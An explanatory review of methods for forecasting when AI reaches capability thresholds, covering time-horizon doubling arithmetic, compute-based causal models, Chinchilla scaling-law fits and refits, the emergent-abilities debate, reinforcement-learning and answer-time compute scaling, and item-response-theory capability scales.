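# Scaling-law and capability-growth models for forecasting AI capability thresholds

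## What a capability-growth forecast is made of

A capability-growth forecast estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, such as the ability to write all the code at an AI company. The forecaster treats ability as a quantity, works out how fast it has been growing, and calculates when it will pass the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two methods of this kind alongside expert surveys and prediction markets. One extends a measured trend, while the other starts from the growth of computing hardware and the funding for it.

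### From inputs to a date

Most of these forecasts concern large language models. A large language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the formula is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

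Training has three direct inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training. Developers measure data in tokens. Algorithms are the training methods. A better method reaches the same ability with less compute, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. Research effort is an indirect input that acts through the other three. It consists of the people, the experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that find better methods.

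More input makes a model more capable, but nobody can observe capability directly. Forecasters instead infer this "latent capability" from results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some benchmarks give a percentage, while others lead to a more informative unit, such as the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters normally fit trends only to frontier models, those at or near the best measured capability at their release, because they want to know when the best system will reach a threshold.

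The threshold has to be a value on the same scale as the score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, sets it at 167 hours, roughly what one person works in a month. A forecaster who cares about something vaguer, such as "automating research", has to decide what score would correspond to it, and this decision can affect the forecast more than the curve fitting does. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

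The last step of the forecast produces a probability distribution over dates rather than a single date, because every earlier step is uncertain.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Many quantities in this field grow by multiplication. On an ordinary graph, a quantity that keeps doubling at a steady rate looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the same growth makes a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

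Given a doubling time, dating a threshold takes one line:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold. Suppose the best models now have a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success, and the threshold is a work-year of 2,000 hours. Sixteen hours is a natural starting point because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and maintains the time-horizon measurements, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above it are unreliable with its present tasks. The threshold is 125 times the current horizon, which is just under seven doublings (2⁷ is 128). Reaching it would take about 28 months at four months per doubling, or 49 months at seven.

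| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

If the clock starts in May 2026, the work-year arrives in September 2028 or in June 2030.

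Both doubling times are based on data. METR (2026) gives 196.5 days (about six and a half months) over its full series of models and 130.8 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023. Choosing between them means judging whether the recent past is a better guide than the whole record, and in the example that choice changes the forecast by well over a year.

Mistakes about the starting point or the threshold shift the forecast date less than one might expect. If the true horizon today is 8 hours instead of 16, the forecaster adds one doubling. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one (at 80% success, a stricter standard than in the example). That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month pace he was assuming.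 An error in the doubling time stretches or shrinks the entire wait, so it shifts the date by more months when the threshold is further away.

Forecasters produce a range of dates by repeating the calculation many times with slightly different inputs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses a simple version of this method. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of frontier models' horizons and extends the line to find when it crosses 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. Then it draws a new sample from the list of models and refits the line, repeating this 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the crossing dates forms the band, which shows how much the dates depend on which models are on the list. The band does not include uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, as the paper acknowledges, and it assumes that the trend continues.

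The statistical part of the uncertainty can look modest. METR's 95% interval for the faster doubling time, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year 25 to 37 months away. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an 80% interval for the work-month that is only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. The paper also lists factors that could break the trend (growth in compute, training for independent action, automation of AI research), and a narrow interval does not account for them.

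### Extrapolating the trend, or modelling what drives it

Trend extrapolation, the method used in the worked example, plots capability against time. Time is a proxy for the chips, data and research added over the years, so extending the line assumes that these will continue to be added at the same pace.

A causal model plots capability against inputs such as compute, then forecasts those inputs. This takes more work and more assumptions than extrapolating capability by date, and for a long time it may give the same forecast. If compute has grown by the same factor every year, and each such increase has multiplied capability by the same amount, then capability on a log scale forms a straight line against both the date and the log of compute. Both methods then fit the past equally well, but their forecasts will differ once an input's growth rate changes.

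Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the case of a slowdown. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, which measures how far better methods stretch each FLOP. The growth rate of Y is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each percent of extra compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute as well. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this experimental compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress, with one constant for how much additional experiments help and another for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a short adjustment, A grows in fixed proportion to experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow together, everything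 on the right-hand side moves with compute, so that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

In the worked example at four months per doubling, if compute growth halves after a year, three doublings are complete by then and the other four take eight months each. The work-year horizon therefore arrives after 44 months instead of 28. A trend line fitted at the end of the first year would not show the delay. Whitfill and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, the one-month horizon moved from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success and came seven years later at 80% success. The delay is longest for distant thresholds, because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

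Whitfill and colleagues tested the proportionality on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each developer had used the same methods at several sizes. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute across about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. For most of these models, they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks instead of measuring it. They do not regard the result as decisive.

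A different causal model can give a different answer for the same slowdown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adopts an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons came from algorithms and the rest from compute. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace while compute growth halved, total growth would fall by 27%. The doubling time would lengthen from four months to about five and a half, and the work-year in the example would arrive after 34 months instead of 44. The ten-month difference between the two models comes entirely from whether better software is assumed to depend mainly on hardware for experiments or mainly on researchers.

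That question became pressing in November 2026, this time because of a reported acceleration. METR had spent about eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that a combined index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

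Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the attribution using a causal model borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour alone, human or artificial, speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. A forecaster can extend the steeper trend line without settling this dispute, but one using a causal model has to settle it because AI assistance and compute purchases may well grow at different rates from here.

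*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used both methods on this evidence to estimate when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The causal model, restricted to runs that matched METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027. This was earlier partly because automation in the model speeds up further automation, and partly because the runs that matched began from a higher level of research skill. Requiring the runs to match the slower pace of May 2026 as well moved the date later. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

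### Smooth growth and sudden crossings

Both methods assume continuity, meaning that capability next year will lie near the line rather than far above it. The assumption rests partly on track record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that large jumps are rare in technology generally, and that the general capabilities of AI systems have tended not to jump, even where performance on particular tasks has. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, for example, finds no jump in the best program's rating worth more than ten years of ordinary progress between 1984 and 2018, though one worth four years stands out in 2008 against otherwise regular progress. Steady progress can still look sudden to anyone who only follows who wins the match, because at some point the program's rating passes the human champion's.

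Such surprises arise because a gain of a few points in reliability per step can turn a useless system into a dependable one on long tasks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) considers a task of r steps in which the model gets each step right with probability q and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is q^r, which is what matters to an employer deciding whether to hand over a job. For a task of 50 steps, raising q from 90% to 95% lifts the chance of success from 0.5% to 8%, which a user would hardly notice. At 98% per step it is 36%, at 99% it is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%.

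Any pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a model's hidden score Z grows smoothly but the test records only whether Z exceeds a cut-off τ, the results can show a sudden jump. The paper recommends replacing all-or-nothing marking with a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability appeared suddenly.

This does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer, rather than marking answers right or wrong. Performance still improved only after the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition, changing only the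 random seed, and scored them on a continuous measure of error. The results still fell into separate clusters. So a forecaster has fairly good grounds for extrapolating a broad average over many tasks, but much weaker grounds for predicting when a particular skill will appear.

The work-year example also assumes that the trend continues well beyond the longest tasks now available, which take people about 30 hours; 2,000 hours is some 67 times that. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks, if anyone could build them, to follow the straight line observed so far. Growth there could be unusually flat or unusually steep. A score of 2,000 hours might also overstate what a system could do in an office, because METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically marked, and METR itself compares them to what a new hire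 with little context could do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes in real research at those companies are far shorter than benchmark horizons imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the trend could reach 2,000 hours on schedule before companies have a system they could give a year's work.

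## Scaling laws: from training compute to task scores

A causal forecast needs a rule for turning projected compute into projected ability, and scaling laws are the usual candidates. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's loss or performance from its compute, size or data. Compute predicts loss well as long as the developer keeps the same training methods, but loss predicts benchmark scores less well. Neither relationship covers the compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning after the main training, or for longer and repeated attempts at answering.

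### From compute to loss

Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 to about 16%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that multiplying one of these by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the size of the model cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised spending extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

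Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and came to a different view. They fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

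With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the larger run needs a hundred times the compute. The loss falls by only 6%, although the part above the floor E halves.

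Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

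Kaplan and colleagues had undervalued data partly because they used one schedule length for all their models. The schedule, set in advance, makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training goes on. A run measured halfway through its schedule has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point. Training on less data therefore looked worse than it was, which distorted their estimate of how best to divide compute.

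The correction matters to forecasters because it changed the performance they should expect from a given amount of compute. The formula implies that a model with 35 billion parameters, trained on 700 billion tokens, would match Gopher's loss with less than a third of its compute. A forecast extrapolated from models with Gopher's ratio of parameters to training tokens would therefore have been too pessimistic. Each scaling law describes one way of training, and developers keep changing their methods.

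### The refit

Even for a fixed way of training, the constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to 240 of the original runs and got noticeably different constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
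|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.01/N^0.3478 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with both multiplied by ten | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. This also made the error bars implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals so tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably carried out fewer than 500. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

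The practical advice still holds, since Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the refit and with two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays nearly constant when α and β are nearly equal.

The forecast for larger models fared worse. Two curves can agree closely over the observed runs and still disagree far beyond them. The original formula gives a loss of 1.814 for the run with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, slightly below 1.817, the lowest loss any model could reach under the refitted formula. That minimum has a standard error of 0.03, so the refit doesn't settle where loss would stop improving either.

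*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and checked its predictions against larger ones. The formula described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs widened. In the original Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve where a power law should give a straight line. Lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs had different slopes.

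Still, a developer that controls its own training can forecast its models' loss well. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss with a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is again a floor. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models trained in the same way, some with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without partial results, and reports that the final loss matched "with high accuracy". OpenAI had built its training software to behave predictably at different sizes, which outside forecasters can't assume of the next model from a company they know little about.

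Loss is also a poor measure for comparing companies' models. It depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, and on which text the developer uses for testing. A few forecasts set their threshold on loss, but most thresholds concern tasks, and for those the forecaster has to estimate task performance from loss.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. If many important abilities were like this, a smooth forecast of loss would be little help in predicting when a model could do a particular job.

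Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the apparent jumps, much as success on the 50-step task rose sharply while reliability per step rose steadily. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), the illusion also depends on plotting only a few, widely spaced models. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing metrics with ones that give partial credit, the jumps they examined became smooth improvements. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks through their choice of metric.

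*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, doubts that the jumps disappeared, because discontinuities remained in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks. The survey also disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, never show emergence. They used a demanding test, counting emergence only when the gap between the best and worst scores was 100 times the median difference.

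*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues, as a second reply, that a multiple-choice metric should reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and that some continuous metrics reward other things. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns, so lower is better. On a four-option test with evenly distributed correct answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. Part of a smooth improvement on such a metric could therefore come before the model has learned the task at all.

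*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also reports a third position, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed jumps to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. On this account, larger models get better at using the examples and don't acquire a separate skill for each task.

The metric argument helps forecasters less than it might seem to. Even if a smooth quantity underlies every jump, a forecaster still has to find the value at which a model gets the whole job right. If no existing model can do the job, the data don't show that value. Once one model can, the forecaster can use its loss to estimate when others will follow, but the most interesting date, when the first model succeeded, has already passed.

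Schaeffer later treated the prediction of benchmark scores as an open problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A model's score on such a question depends on the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the right one, so the probability of the right answer is not enough to predict the score.

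### Fitting scores in two steps

Developers can partly get around this problem by fitting two curves. The first relates compute to the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. The second is an S-shaped curve that relates that loss to the percentage of questions the model gets right. Meta used this method to forecast benchmark scores for its Llama 3 models. Small models often score no better than chance, so their accuracy is almost uninformative, but their loss on the correct answers already falls measurably as compute increases. Developers can also fit the second curve to data from older and larger models, which score well above chance.

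Where the S-curve is steep, small errors in predicted loss cause large errors in the predicted score. On a hypothetical four-option test, accuracy might be 45% at a loss of 1.92, 62% at 1.90 and 80% at 1.88. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss, about 1%, would then shift the predicted score by about 17 points. The two Chinchilla formulas give losses that differ by more than 0.02 even for Chinchilla itself.

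Most forecasters can't train a series of small models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore used public models from many developers. They treated scores on many benchmarks as the result of a few underlying abilities, and allowed the rate at which those abilities improve with compute to differ between model families. This gives forecasters far more data at almost no cost, but other conditions aren't held fixed. A developer's larger models may also be newer, with better data and methods, and the fit can wrongly attribute all of the improvement to compute.

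### Attainable scores at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether such relationships last in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They asked what score a developer could expect from a given amount of compute for pretraining (the main phase, in which the model learns to predict text), after the usual further training. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of openly available models and more than 2,000 new ones, covering releases from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks.

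Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. Their fitting method does this by penalising a curve about 49 times as heavily for lying below a data point as for lying the same distance above one. They did not fit the average score, because many people modify public models badly. They also did not fit the best score, because the best of a thousand attempts will beat the best of ten even if nothing has improved, and a single model may have trained on the test questions. One modified version of a small Llama model scored 83% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same model scored 36%.

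The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that levels off at both ends:

attainable score = floor + range × 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀C))

C is pretraining compute, b sets the steepness, and a and b together set where the curve rises fastest. To test the curve, Zhang and colleagues sorted the models from a public leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next.

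If the sigmoid curve held, 2% of the models in the next period would score above it. The actual share differed from 2% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The average difference was 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 points for a more flexible curve. The other error measure also counts how far scores lie from the curve. On that measure, the sigmoid and the flexible curve had nearly equal errors, both about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

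| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold in later periods? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Moved, mainly early on |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

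For the four benchmarks marked "yes", the error in the share of models above the curve stayed within two percentage points. This is a loose standard, because only 2% of models should lie above the curve, and a share two points too high would be double that. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because Zhang and colleagues only compared models in the range of compute that both periods shared. Their result is good evidence that the relationship between compute and scores lasted from one quarter to the next, but it gives no direct evidence about models larger than any in the data.

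The newly evaluated models were released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed, so they tested the old curves over a longer period. On most benchmarks, nearly all of these models still scored below the curves. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the gains there appeared mainly among models with the most compute.

A separate fit used model size and release date instead of compute. In this fit, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers had found ways to make small models much better at mathematics, while knowledge still depended heavily on size. Post-training also added most on the benchmarks whose curves had moved. On MMLU-Pro, models were already close to the attainable score after pretraining alone.

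Commercial frontier models show a similar split, though with fewer data points. In the public data that Zhang and colleagues used, scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and mock competition papers did not. A forecast of pretraining compute is therefore useful for predicting a threshold that mostly requires knowledge. For thresholds that depend on mathematics, or probably on other skills with checkable answers, the forecaster also needs a model of how quickly post-training is improving.

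### Reinforcement learning

Much of that later training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, the training data changes as the model improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect RL to follow different scaling laws from pretraining. The study fits laws that relate performance to total training compute, but argues that such laws do not exist for every RL environment.

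For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed another sigmoid:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is now the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the gain rises with compute. With s equal to 2, close to the paper's value for its own method, a third of C_mid gives 10% of the gain and three times C_mid gives 90%. So 80% of the gain comes within this ninefold increase in compute, and further compute adds very little. Pretraining gains under the Chinchilla formula also get smaller, but they have no comparable cut-off.

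Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) on experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. They estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02 from three repeats of one run. The predictions were good, but they extrapolated by only a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of up to 10,000.

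The ceiling also depends on choices other than the amount of compute. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. A forecaster can therefore predict the rest of a particular run fairly well, but has little basis for predicting the ceiling of next year's methods.

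The curve may not level off where the sigmoid puts it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to the same RL runs, a sigmoid of this kind and a "log-sigmoid", and both described the observed training well. Forecasters can't tell from those fits which formula to trust at much larger scales.

Reinforcement learning (RL) weakens the link between total training compute and capability because RL compute started from a small base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used RL compute equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Increasing that RL compute tenfold would raise the total by only about a third. They also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Capability could rise sharply over such a step while total compute barely moved on a logarithmic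 chart. It could not keep rising with so little extra compute, because a second tenfold increase from R1-Zero's starting point would more than triple the total. A capability trend fitted to these years may therefore partly reflect a one-off expansion of RL compute.

### Compute spent at answering time

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question, without training it further. The simplest way is to let it try repeatedly and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

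*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the results over a whole benchmark can follow a power law. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. But a benchmark mixes easy problems with very hard ones, and after many attempts most of the unsolved ones are hard. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99.

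Repeated attempts only help if something can pick out the correct one. A program can do that for a mathematical proof or for code with good tests, but not for most office work. The other common method is to let the model reason longer before it answers, and the effect of this is hard to separate from that of RL. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length during training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. So some of the apparent gain from better training comes from spending more compute on every answer.

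A model's score depends on how much is spent per question as well as on its training compute. A forecast that AI will be able to do some job by 2028 is therefore incomplete unless it also gives a price, because a company willing to pay for a thousand attempts might have AI that can do the job well before a company that will pay for only one.

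## Measuring general capability as one hidden quantity

The formulas in the last section predict scores on one benchmark at a time. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score so close to 100% that the test no longer separates them. Very hard tests, on the other hand, cannot separate weak models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A trend covering many years therefore has to combine tests of different difficulty.

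### Joining easy and hard tests

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

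C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%. If α is 0.2 per point, a model 10 points above D has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|
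| −20 points | 2% |
| −10 points | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +10 points | 88% |
| +20 points | 98% |
| +30 points | 99.8% |

A ten-point gain in capability raises a benchmark score by 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but by less than two at the top, where a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the increase.

Benchmarks can be put on a common capability scale because some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. On the older one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is 10 points more capable than A. On the newer one, B scores only 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 10 points more capable than B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

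Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores on whole benchmarks, because question-level results are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the result.

### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from outside sources that did not always test models the same way. They left out models with three or fewer scores, which do little to connect the benchmarks. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so it did not build in any steady trend over time in the results.

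Scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every C and every D changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

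The formula described most benchmarks well. For those with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, although Ho and colleagues had fitted it to the same scores. Time horizons gave a more independent check. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between C and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had also measured, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

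They also looked for signs that developers had trained their models to do well on particular tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that AI companies had publicised than on others, a gap equal to less than three months of progress at the overall rate. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced similar gaps, so the result isn't good evidence of gaming, but it doesn't rule it out, since developers may also prepare for tests they don't publicise.

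Among models that were the most capable at release, C rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The main estimate uses models from 2023 onwards. Refitting with randomly chosen benchmarks left out hardly changed the rate, but adding the few earlier models lowered it to 0.42, below the original interval.

### Detecting an acceleration

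A common scale could also provide early warning that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data, so they knew when the change happened. They generated models whose capability grew at a steady rate and then at twice that rate, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and looked for a bend in the frontier trend.

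The method detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every new model followed the faster trend. Noisier scores caused long delays. False alarms were a more serious problem. When the simulated trend had not changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions.

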